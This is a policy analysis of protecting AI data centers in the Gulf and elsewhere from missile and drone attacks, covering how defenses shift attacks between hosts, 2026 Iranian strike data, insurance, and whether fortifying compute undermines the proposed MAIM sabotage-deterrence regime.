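value × chance of success

Suppose host A has a compute site worth 100 to the attacker, host B has one worth 60, and an attack on an undefended site succeeds 90 percent of the time. Attacking A is worth 90 on average and attacking B is worth 54, so the attacker strikes A. Then the patron sends A an air defense battery that cuts the chance of success to 40 percent. Attacking A is now worth 40 on average, less than the 54 for B, so the attacker moves to B.

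If the hosts lose what the attacker gains, the total expected loss falls from 90 to 54, but B, which previously expected to lose nothing, now bears all of it. The attacker switches to B when the chance of success at A drops below 54 percent, because 100 × 0.54 equals the value of attacking B. Reducing that chance further, such as from 54 percent to 40, helps nobody while B is undefended.

Dispersal can also shift the danger to another host. If A splits its site into five smaller ones worth 20 each, attacking any one of them is worth 18, and the attacker again prefers B. The UAE's plan to spread its AI campus across the country could therefore make a large single site in a neighboring state a more attractive target.

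The attacker can also choose not to attack. Suppose it values saving its weapons and avoiding retaliation at 45. The battery at A then deters an attack on A, but the attacker still strikes B unless its chance of success there is below 75 percent (60 × 0.75 = 45). Defenses at one site deter an attack altogether only if the expected value of striking each other site within reach is also below 45.

### Dividing a limited defense

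*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell 2007) analyzes how a defender should divide scarce resources when the attacker chooses its target afterwards. In the basic case, where protecting one site does not help protect the others, the defender does best by minimizing the highest payoff the attacker can expect from any site.

Suppose the patron has enough weapons to take a total of 50 percentage points off the chances of success at the two sites. If it uses all of them at A, the attacker goes to B and expects 54. If it takes about 41 points off at A and 9 at B, both attacks are worth about 49:

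100 × (0.90 − 0.4125) = 60 × (0.90 − 0.0875) = 48.75

B should therefore get a few guns even though its site is worth much less.

Powell also considers spending that protects every site at once, such as intelligence or border defense. In the Gulf, destroying launchers and sharing warnings have this effect. If such a measure lowers an attack's chance of success by 20 percentage points at every site, attacking A is worth 70 and attacking B is worth 42. The attacker still prefers A, and no risk shifts from one host to the other. This is a reason to share radar tracks, in addition to saving interceptors.

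A real defender doesn't know exactly what the attacker values. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) studies such a defender facing an attacker who can see where the defenses are. Defending one location makes attacks on the others more likely, and Bier finds that the defender can exploit this, sometimes by deliberately leaving a location undefended. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) find that a defender may prefer to leave a site vulnerable even if protecting it would cost nothing.

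That result makes more sense when the patron and the hosts value the sites differently. Suppose the United States would lose 100 if the site at A, which an American company uses, were destroyed, but only 20 if the site at B, which serves local banks, were destroyed. With the battery at A and nothing at B, the attacker strikes B, and the expected American loss is 18. Free guns that cut the chance of success at B to 60 percent would make attacking B worth only 36 to the attacker, which would then strike A instead, raising the expected American loss to 40. B's government wants the guns, but the United States is better off if B doesn't have them. There is no public evidence that Washington reasons this way, but a host without a battery could reasonably ask whether it does.

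Bier and colleagues also find that a defender prefers to allocate resources centrally. When hosts buy their own defenses, the attacker turns to host B after host A installs a battery, then back to A after B adds guns. Each government pays partly to shift attacks onto its neighbor. The Gulf states buy most of their air defenses separately.

### Whether to show the defenses

A hidden battery can surprise an attacker only once. The first time, the attacker expects to gain 90 from striking A but gains 40, and the hosts lose less than they would have from a strike on B. An attacker that knows interceptors are scarce may also assume that a site with no visible battery has none. Bier and colleagues find that the defender prefers to make its allocation public.

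A campus owner may know that losing one pumping station could stop the whole site. Extra protection there would limit the damage from an attack, but it could also show the attacker where to aim. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, finds that under some conditions the defender does best to allocate its resources as if it did not know which site was weakest. On a campus, that could mean giving every pumping station the same concrete walls and putting the extra effort into spare pumps, which a satellite can't see.

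### Many weapons and political motives

An attacker with many weapons can strike several targets at once. On March 1, 2026, Iran's attacks on Gulf states involved 867 drones and 339 missiles, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. If the attacker strikes both hosts whether or not they are defended, the expected loss without defenses is 90 + 54 = 144. The battery at A reduces it to 94, and B is no worse off. Displacement is then partial, as planners redirect some of the drones that no longer have much chance of hitting A.

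An attacker may also choose a well-defended target for political reasons. With the battery in place, the attacker returns to A if it values the site there at more than 135, because 135 × 0.4 = 54. If the attacker places that extra 35 percent of value on the site, perhaps because A hosts an American base or cooperates with an enemy, the battery no longer changes which host it attacks.

### Evidence from terrorism and crime

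The best-known evidence that attackers shift to less defended targets comes from airports. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Fortifying embassies likewise reduced attacks on the buildings, but assassinations of officials outside them increased. In 2010, Patrick Brandt and Sandler found that as governments better protected official and military targets, terrorists shifted toward businesses and private individuals. A commercial data center near a defended air base resembles those less protected targets.

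Research on ordinary crime is more reassuring. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as locks, cameras and better lighting. They found displacement in 26 percent of their observations, while in 27 percent crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not cover. When crime moved to a new area, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the original one.

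Benefits can spread beyond the protected area because offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends. Missile defense spreads them more directly, since a THAAD battery covers everything within its reach, including sites its owner never meant to defend.

A state at war is probably closer to a terrorist group than to a burglar, because its political aim gives it reason to look for another way to succeed when a burglar might give up for the night. Russia's turn to Ukraine's smaller substations may be an example. None of these studies covers missile attacks by a state, so they are little help in estimating how much danger a defensive battery would shift to other hosts.

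### What happened in the Gulf

Iran concentrated its attacks on the UAE rather than on Oman, which had the weakest air defenses. The UAE had Patriot and THAAD, and had reportedly added Israeli systems after the Houthi attacks of 2022, while Oman had neither Patriot nor THAAD. The UAE received about 55 percent of the drones and missiles that CSIS counted in the first week. Over the 41 days of the first campaign, it received nearly half of the more than 6,000 that Iran fired at seven Arab countries, according to EurAsian Times (2026).

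Launch counts exaggerate Iran's preference for the UAE, because a strong defense can force an attacker to send more weapons. An attacker has to send about 167 drones to get ten through a defense that stops 94 percent of them, but only 20 if the defense stops half. The number of separate attacks is a fairer measure. ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) counts 172 attacks on non-military sites by Iran and the groups it backs in Iraq between February 28 and July 30. The table shows these counts alongside the defenses each host owns.

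| Host | Patriot or THAAD | Feb. 28–Apr. 8 | Apr. 9–June 17 | From June 18 | Share of all attacks that did damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Both | 47 | 2 | 0 | 82% |
| Kuwait | Patriot | 32 | 1 | 10 | 88% |
| Bahrain | Patriot | 27 | 0 | 7 | 68% |
| Saudi Arabia | Both | 26 | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| Qatar | Patriot | 11 | 0 | 0 | 55% |
| Oman | Neither | 7 | 1 | 0 | 88% |

The UAE is still first, with 28 percent of the attacks, and Oman is last, even though seven of the eight attacks there did damage. The damage rates are probably too high, because a monitor can't always tell what an intercepted drone was aimed at. But Oman's rate is high enough to show that failed attacks weren't the reason Iran attacked Oman least.

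Political alignment explains the pattern of Iran's strikes better than weak defenses do. Kurdistan24's *The UAE as Iran’s Central Pressure Point in the Gulf Conflict* reports that the analyst H.A. Hellyer told AFP the UAE's ties to both the United States and Israel made it a prime target. Oman and Qatar acted as mediators. Dhafer Al-Ajmi, a military analyst quoted in Alhurra's *Iran’s Gulf Strikes*, thinks Iran pressed some Gulf states hard while keeping channels open to others, to keep them from forming a united front.

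Distance also affects which countries are attacked. In the first month, 80 to 83 percent of Iranian launches were at Gulf states and the rest were at Israel, according to Al Majalla's *UAE bears the brunt of Iran attacks in the Gulf*. Iran can reach the Gulf with short-range missiles and slow drones, while Israel is much farther away. But Israel also has some of the world's best defenses, so the split is equally consistent with Iran turning to less defended targets.

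The value of particular targets also mattered. In early May, almost a month into the ceasefire, an attack hit Fujairah in the UAE, where a pipeline lets Emirati oil bypass the Strait of Hormuz. No other state was attacked that day, according to Egypt Independent's *Two reasons why Iran may have attacked the UAE on Monday*. Iran's military denied responsibility.

A defensive battery can make its host a more valuable target, depending on who supplies it. Israel lent the UAE an Iron Dome system with Israeli personnel, and RUSI's *Iran War Grew UAE–Israel Security Ties* argues that closer military cooperation with Israel exposes the UAE more to Iranian retaliation. In the two-host model, such a battery lowers the chance that an attack on A succeeds but raises A's value to the attacker. If that value rises by more than 35 percent, the attacker keeps targeting A.

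The most useful comparison is between the UAE and Kuwait after mid-June. Both had probably used up similar shares of their Patriot interceptors in March. But after Iran and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on June 17, Iran attacked non-military sites in Kuwait ten times and did not attack any in the UAE. ACLED attributes the difference to diplomacy. The UAE had restored flights and trade with Iran, while Kuwait and Bahrain remained hostile and attacked Iran in early July. The UAE's THAAD batteries could account for some of the difference, but Iran had struck the UAE 47 times when those batteries had more interceptors.

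Displacement may still have happened on a smaller scale. Saudi Arabia, where less than a third of the attacks did damage, received only one of the 18 attacks after mid-June. Iran threatened Stargate UAE in April but struck Amazon's buildings in Bahrain in July, when Bahrain had probably used up more of its Patriot interceptors than any other host. Iran may have been looking for weak defenses, but it may also have been angry with Bahrain.

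In 2026, how often Iran struck a host seems to have depended more on the host's politics and location than on its air defenses. Diplomacy can also shift attacks to other hosts. If Iran wanted to hurt an American partner in July, the UAE's reconciliation with Tehran may have left Kuwait and Bahrain as the remaining targets. ACLED expects the UAE's safety not to last if Iran's own infrastructure comes under heavy attack.

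### Which hosts are exposed

Attackers can turn only to targets within reach, so defending Abu Dhabi might lead Iran to send drones to Oman, but not to Malaysia. In their Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars list Oman with Saudi Arabia as a country whose government is committing to data centers of several gigawatts. Oman's role as a mediator has protected it better than air defense batteries have protected its neighbors. A huge campus full of American companies' chips would make Oman a more valuable target and might make its neutrality less convincing, and Oman has no Patriots to defend it if neutrality fails.

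ACLED cites reports that American forces based in host countries have let some projectiles pass when these did not threaten American troops. This saves interceptors but leaves whatever the host has built outside the bases at risk. An ordinary cloud building in Bahrain can therefore be within range of a Patriot battery and still have little protection.

Malaysia has neither Patriots nor a defense treaty with the United States. American, Chinese and other firms are building many data centers in Johor, across the strait from Singapore and its undersea cables. Vogt and Kollars find a direct Chinese attack on Malaysia hard to imagine. They think that in a wider war, China could use diplomatic pressure or other coercion to deny American firms access to their data centers there. It could also try to restrict the flow of data from Johor to Singapore, which gives the American military logistical support.

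Displacement could therefore change the method of attack as well as the place. If Taiwan surrounded its new data centers with missile batteries, China might find it easier to pressure Malaysia's government than to fire at either country. Air defenses in Johor wouldn't help against political pressure. American firms would need spare capacity elsewhere, and Malaysia would need a patron willing to make up for lost Chinese trade.

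### Insurers, tenants and builders

Steve Witkoff, a U.S. presidential envoy, said in the spring that the Gulf carries a "risk premium" because its data centers might be blown up, according to MEPEI's *Navigating AI in the Gulf*. Insurance is where an owner pays that premium most directly. Without overheads and profit, a fair price for a year's cover is

yearly chance of a strike × loss from a strike

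A site with a 2 percent chance of a strike that would do $3 billion of damage should pay $60 million a year. If the patron puts a battery in the next country and the site's risk rises to 3 percent, its payment rises to $90 million, though nothing at the site has changed. Displacement can therefore raise what a host without a battery pays, even if it is never attacked.

Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover. Insurers don't publish their prices for individual data centers, so public information can't show whether they consider Bahrain more dangerous than Qatar, for example.

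Tenants' decisions are easier to see. OpenAI was expected to take 20 percent of the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi but still had no lease there in September, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarized by Tom's Hardware. The company had enough demand to lease a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company in August, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

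OpenAI hasn't given up on Abu Dhabi either. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), the company has signed agreements there on energy, investment and public services, and regional funds are reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Construction also continues. In November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed OpenAI as the cluster's user and projected that the full gigawatt would be ready in early 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion.

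OpenAI's behavior is consistent with wanting Emirati customers and capital but preferring not to commit to a building that Iran has threatened. But the delay could also come from export licenses, the campus redesign or the price, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI sees the danger.

The host carries much of the financial risk of Stargate UAE, even though the project bears American companies' names. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips. Soliman notes that in many of these deals the Gulf state supplies the capital, which greatly reduces the American company's risk. If a missile destroyed the site, Abu Dhabi would probably lose most of the hardware, while OpenAI would lose computing capacity. Abu Dhabi therefore has the strongest reason to pay for the defenses, and its American partners are under less pressure to act.

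Builders could also avoid the risk by going elsewhere. After the March strikes, some people in Washington proposed moving AI work out of the Gulf, which Soliman (2026) opposes in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*. But building in the United States is getting harder. In one poll, the share of Americans who opposed data centers in their communities rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. Companies that can't build at home may look for a foreign host that seems safer than the UAE. If several choose the same one, they will create a new concentrated target.

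### Sharing the cost

In the two-host example, the battery cuts A's expected loss by 90 and raises B's by 54. A could compensate B in full and still be 36 better off. Nobody has arranged such a payment between Gulf hosts, but a common insurance fund could have a similar effect. Protected hosts and the companies using their sites would pay in, and the fund would pay out wherever the strike hit.

Washington could also act as a backup insurer, as Harding suggests in her CSIS article. After September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government repays insurers part of their losses from a large terrorist attack in the United States. A version for allied compute sites would have to cover attacks abroad and in open war. It would also need a cap, since the loss of one gigawatt cluster could exceed $30 billion.

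The hardest part of designing such a scheme is setting the premiums. Equal premiums would encourage risky building, but if premiums match risk, hosts without air defense batteries pay the most, partly because the patron defended someone else. A reasonable compromise would charge each owner for the risks it can control, such as a single shared cooling plant or a lack of spare transformers. The patron could then cover the part of the premium that results from its own decisions about where to put batteries.

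Shared protection would deal with displacement more directly. Soliman proposes that defense arrangements give compute sites the same priority as energy facilities, either through agreements with the United States or within a collective Gulf framework. He describes two ways to do this:

- Each cluster gets its own ring of air defenses. This concentrates weapons where the money is, but it gives an attacker the strongest reason to go elsewhere.
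- National air defenses cover data centers along with hospitals and power grids. This leaves fewer soft targets inside the country, but it costs more, and the attacker can still turn to a neighbor.

A collective framework could go further by dividing weapons among the hosts according to where the next attack is most likely, much as the central defender does in the paper by Bier and colleagues. Gulf governments would have to give up some control over their batteries, which they have so far refused to do. A smaller step would be a common reserve of guns, interceptor drones and crews that could move to whichever host Iran threatened next. Moving them would take days, so the reserve could not stop the first attack on a new host, but it might stop later ones.

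## Does defending compute weaken deterrence by sabotage?

Some AI strategists want large data centers to stay open to attack. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued for this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). MAIM depends on the threat of sabotage, which could weaken if AI data centers, whether in Texas or Abu Dhabi, became harder to attack.

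### Why rivals would sabotage a project

Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of it might develop weapons far faster than anyone else, perhaps including missile defenses that could make its rivals' nuclear forces useless. A state that built it and lost control of it could endanger everyone. Both risks give rivals a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

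In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider an "intelligence recursion" the most plausible route to such dominance. In a recursion, many AI systems do AI research without people, and each generation designs the next. A country that started one a few months before its rivals might finish far ahead of them.

The rivals could respond with increasing force, on what strategists call an escalation ladder:

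1. Spy on the project to learn how far it has got.
2. Sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting a training run.
3. Attack its computers openly.
4. Hit the data center or its power supply with missiles.
5. Attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A rival would start with milder measures and escalate only if the project continued, which leaves time to negotiate. As David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in *Refining MAIM* (2025), the threat to disable a project is a form of deterrence by denial, because a state won't begin a project that it expects to fail. Air defense around a data center is also deterrence by denial, but it deters the saboteur rather than the state building the data center. More effective air defense therefore makes the threat of sabotage a weaker deterrent.

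Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that nobody can defend an above-ground site from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. Burying a site would be slow and costly, and a developer that stopped to do it would fall behind. They want governments to reach understandings not to fortify AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja give narrower advice, that states should avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

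The claim about missiles is slightly too strong. Ukraine stopped 24 percent of the Iskander and Kinzhal missiles in the attacks that RUSI examined, and Russia calls the Kinzhal hypersonic. But a saboteur may need only one hit on a shared substation or cooling plant, so even a defense that stops most missiles leaves the site vulnerable.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The model for an understanding against fortification is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It allowed each country to defend two areas against long-range ballistic missiles, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota, but shut those defenses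 down in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

The two countries also gave up mobile, sea-based, air-based and space-based versions of these systems. They could still build defenses against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, keep early-warning radars on their borders and harden their silos.

Strategists thought that mutual vulnerability made nuclear war less likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. The surviving 100 could still destroy 100 targets, so a surprise attack would be suicidal. If the attacker had 200 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying a warhead, and fired two at each surviving warhead, only about four would get through. The same 200 interceptors would make little difference against a first strike by all 1,000 warheads, since about 904 would land. Missile defense would therefore be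 most useful to the side that struck first, and each side would fear that the other might do so. Each would also build more missiles to overcome the other's defenses.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of Cold War stability, which depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, because MAIM tries to keep first strikes possible. If a data center is like a missile silo, defending it removes a temptation to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM relies on preemption instead of retaliation. They answer that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence is itself aggression, so sabotaging it can be self-defense.

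Whether defending a data center weakens deterrence by sabotage depends on what the site is doing. If it serves banks and office workers, defending it doesn't prevent China from protecting itself, but if it is running recursive AI self-improvement, defending it looks more like building a missile shield before a first strike.

The treaty's history is also relevant to allied sites, because its parties promised not to transfer the restricted systems to other states or deploy them abroad. In the 1990s, American and Russian negotiators argued over whether THAAD was one of those systems. In 1997 they agreed to allow interceptors that flew at up to 3 kilometers a second if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometers a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometers. That agreement never took effect, and in 2002 the United States left the treaty to build defenses against smaller hostile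 states. Russia and China worried that the same technology could eventually stop their own missiles. China later objected to the THAAD radar in South Korea for a similar reason.

An understanding not to fortify data centers would go further than the ABM Treaty, which did not restrict hardening. It would also be harder to verify. Satellites could count the launchers and large radars that the treaty limited, but the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons that can be counted and capped.

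### Defenses against Iran and defenses against China

If MAIM would otherwise work, the defenses that a patron might give an allied site would affect it very differently.

| Defense | Against Iran | Against sabotage by a great power |
|---|---|---|
| Guns, jammers and interceptor drones | Stop many drones | Little effect on ballistic missiles or hackers |
| Concrete around transformers, spare parts | Shorten outages | Reduce the damage from a small strike |
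| Patriot and THAAD | Stop many ballistic missiles | Make a larger strike necessary |
| American crew beside the site | Little added deterrence once war has begun | Makes a small strike more likely to kill Americans |
| Burial | Protects the chips | Protects the chips, but leaves cooling exposed |
| Strong cyber defense | Stops many intrusions | Removes the mildest forms of sabotage |

The cheap weapons that would have helped most against the Shaheds in March hardly affect MAIM, because a gun with a range of 4 kilometers can't stop a Chinese ballistic missile. China has little reason to object to such a gun if it can still destroy the site whenever it chooses.

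Patriot and THAAD are more of a problem because they can make a limited strike harder, even though a great power can overwhelm them. Suppose China wants to destroy one cooling plant as a warning. Against an undefended campus, one or two accurate missiles might be enough. Against a full THAAD battery firing two interceptors at each missile, China would have to send 25 to be sure that at least one faced no interceptor. A barrage of that size looks much more like the start of a war than a single missile does.

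The American crew could have a similar effect. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to escalate. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Stargate UAE doesn't meet that standard because it is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, and a missile battery beside it would put more soldiers at risk.

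Without extended deterrence, a foreign site may be easier to sabotage than one in the United States, because a strike on Emirati soil is less likely to bring American retaliation. Extended deterrence is meant to remove that difference. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that Washington commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals American model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues in which credible threats of retaliation for such attacks help rival AI powers coexist. But MAIM depends on rivals being able to attack a dangerous project without expecting ruinous retaliation. A promise to punish any attack on a data center, whoever carries it out, could therefore weaken MAIM more than air defenses would.

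### Why cyber defense cuts deepest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a well-funded AI project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own software flaws, until even the best state hackers struggled to get in. Better surveillance could also make covert sabotage by insiders much harder. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, a situation the paper calls "dangerously unstable". A state might wrongly believe that a data center was training the most advanced AI yet. Without a milder way to interfere, it might fire missiles and risk nuclear war.

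Software fixes also protect every site that runs the same program, so a patron can't easily protect an ally's customer-facing site from hackers without making its own frontier project harder to hack.

Delaney concludes that supporters of MAIM should not pursue "cybersecurity level 5", a standard meant to keep out the most capable states. Without it, rivals could see what a project is doing and disrupt it without missiles, but the model weights would also be easier to steal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, so they too have reason to want strong security. If owners tried to keep out criminals and terrorists but not Chinese intelligence, any flaw they left open for China would also be open to anyone else who found it, including Iran.

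Keeping cyber defenses weak may do little to preserve deterrence, because sabotage by cyberattack may not work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states at war have rarely managed severe, precisely targeted damage through cyberattacks. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. An allied site that serves customers would therefore give up a great deal of protection for an uncertain gain in deterrence. The case for limiting cyber defenses is stronger at a site doing automated AI research, where a failed cyberattack might be followed by a missile strike.

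### Can an outsider tell what a site is for?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognize that a data center running consumer services is not a superintelligence project. They want states to learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary use, so that nobody attacks the ordinary sites. If every state could tell the difference, a patron could defend allied consumer data centers without weakening MAIM.

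Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what the chips are computing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. Analysts could also make the opposite mistake and miss an algorithmic breakthrough elsewhere because they are watching the largest data centers. Arnold cites the surprise in Washington in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model developed for considerably less than its American competitors spent.

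A recursion makes the problem worse because it doesn't need a special building. Its thousands of AI researchers would be copies of a model producing text and code, which is much the same work as serving customers. The owner could switch many of the chips from serving customers to AI research by changing their software. Stargate UAE could therefore go from harmless to worrying within days, with no change that a satellite could detect.

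The boundary between ordinary research and a recursion is also blurred. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of a recursion may already be visible in the crucial role AI coding agents play in AI engineering. If a rival can't tell when AI assistance becomes automation, it may judge a site by its size and defenses. Heavy fortification would then make a site doing only ordinary research look suspicious.

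For now, a government is unlikely to make a secret bid at an allied site, because it would have more control over staff, power and communications at home. Stargate UAE's first phase is also much smaller than the 10-gigawatt American campus that OpenAI leased in August. The full 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would be harder for a rival to ignore.

### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

If MAIM wouldn't work anyway, defending allied compute can't weaken it much. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence reliable. AI improves in small steps, and a state can always take one more without doing anything as clear-cut as launching a nuclear weapon. An attack on a data center may fail, and the owner can rebuild or move the work. The attacker also risks retaliation.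 In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published by RAND, question whether the threat would deter even if the attacks succeeded. A state that gives up its project loses the project, and so does a state that continues and suffers an attack. Let m be the chance that sabotage succeeds, W the gain from winning and X any extra loss from being sabotaged, beyond the loss of the project. Stopping is better than racing only if

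m × X > (1 − m) × W

If a state lost nothing when its AI project was sabotaged, racing would be worth a try whenever sabotage had any chance of failing. In reality, the state would lose its chips, and the attack could start a war. But if the gain from winning the race is five times the loss from being sabotaged, sabotage still has to work more than 83 percent of the time to deter the state from racing.

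MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides still made progress, but more slowly. Abecassis acknowledges that these exercises are a small sample.

Some simple arithmetic supports that expectation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 100 units of AI computing and is adding 200 a year. Missiles destroy 90 percent of what it has. If its suppliers keep delivering, it is back at 100 units in

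90 / 200 = 0.45 years

or about five and a half months. Destroying the chip factories would cause a longer delay because it would also stop the replacements, but many of those factories are in Taiwan, and chips already installed would go on working. The government could also take over the surviving chips. If the leading developer had 20 units before an attack that destroyed half of the country's 100, the government could give it the remaining 50. A badly planned strike could leave the most dangerous project with more computing than before.

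An allied site makes little difference in this example. If five of the 100 units are abroad and perfectly defended, the country has 14.5 units left after the attack instead of 10 and recovers about eight days sooner. The site would matter much more if it held the leading project, or if allies hosted a large share of American computing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many locations will eventually make giant data centers unnecessary, so the threat of sabotage can work only for a time.

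Delaney gives rough odds for MAIM. There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These figures are one researcher's judgments, but they help show how large the objection is. If defending allied sites lowered the second figure from 60 to 55 percent, the chance that MAIM works would fall from about 25 to 23 percent. The first figure may be too high for now. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Mazarr reports that most Chinese experts expect a gradual competition with no sudden moment of defeat.

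Some of the critics would welcome better defenses. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse, harden and actively defend its sites so that neither benefits from breaking the promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise aims to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. These arguments concern American AI in general, but protecting clusters in allied states would fit them well.

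### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these criticisms apply to any race for superintelligence. Poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They think it safer to manage that temptation with warnings, inspections and small first steps than to leave the decision to a panicked government. Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it could neither disrupt a rival's project nor steal its models.

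They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have never specified how bad a cyberattack on the power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them. They add that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice it and interfere.

They reply that even if a determined state would race anyway, MAIM could still make it race more cautiously. It would have to spend money and time on hardening instead of research. If it went on hardening after others had demanded inspections and begun small attacks, its rivals would know that it meant to dominate them.

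Iran's attacks have weakened this last argument. Before March 2026, surrounding a data center with interceptors and concrete would have been strange enough to need an explanation. Now the threat from Iran gives any owner in the Gulf a good reason to do it. So China can't conclude much from blast walls around Stargate UAE, and an American government that really was making a bid for dominance could pass off some of its preparations as defense against Iran.

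The reply makes a stronger case that a race would be dangerous than that sabotage could stop one. Still, a delay of several months could be valuable if the two sides used it to negotiate, so governments have reason not to give up that chance for defenses that do little against Iranian attacks.

### Limited defenses, inspections and declared uses

The simplest compromise is to limit defenses by type. The United States and its allies could protect data centers with guns, jammers, interceptor drones and concrete around the transformers, but leave the chips above ground so that China keeps its ability to strike.

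Ballistic missile defense can't be divided so neatly, because a defense strong enough to stop a serious Iranian attack would also stop a small Chinese one. The American shortage of interceptors postpones the harder choice of whether to provide such a defense until production catches up. Washington could then say it won't assign batteries to individual data centers, though batteries covering a nearby base would still protect some of them.

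A promise to retaliate can be limited more precisely than an interceptor can. Washington could threaten to retaliate against Iran for attacks on Gulf data centers without saying what it would do if China sabotaged a superintelligence project there. China might still suspect that the promise also applied to it.

Inspection would address the uncertainty about what a site is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections and ways to verify where chips are. MIRI considers it circular to use MAIM to obtain inspections, because a state cannot credibly threaten sabotage until it knows a rival has crossed a line, and it needs inspections to know that. The host of an allied site could avoid this problem by making inspection a condition of the lease. It has reason to do so, since it would suffer the attack if a rival guessed wrong.

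Inspectors would not need to read the model's weights or customers' messages. A site that serves the public sends out answers all day, with traffic that rises and falls with demand, while a fleet of AI researchers would mostly exchange data inside the building. Meters on the outgoing cables and the power supply might reveal a large shift from public service to AI research, although an operator could disguise it with fake traffic. Surprise visits and records of what software the chips run would make cheating harder. OpenAI and Washington would probably resist Chinese inspectors in Abu Dhabi, so a neutral body might have to carry out the inspections.

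The declaration could be short. The patron, the host and the company would state that a site serves customers, that nobody will use it for fully automated AI research, and that they will give notice before this changes. They could also declare that the site does no military work, which would strengthen its protection under the laws of war. Delaney considers research on verification worth funding whether or not one supports MAIM.

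Such a declaration would be hardest to keep after an attack on research sites in the United States. The US government would then want every surviving chip, and a defended cluster in the Gulf would be an obvious place to resume the work. A rival that foresaw this might put the Gulf site on its target list from the start. The agreement would therefore have to forbid moving a sabotaged project to an allied site, and the host would have to be willing to cut off the site's power if the United States tried.

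MIRI's preferred alternative would rule out this compromise. Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, because outsiders can monitor those more easily than research. A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could then cross that line by its size alone, whatever its owners declared, and anyone defending it would be protecting a facility that broke the rules.
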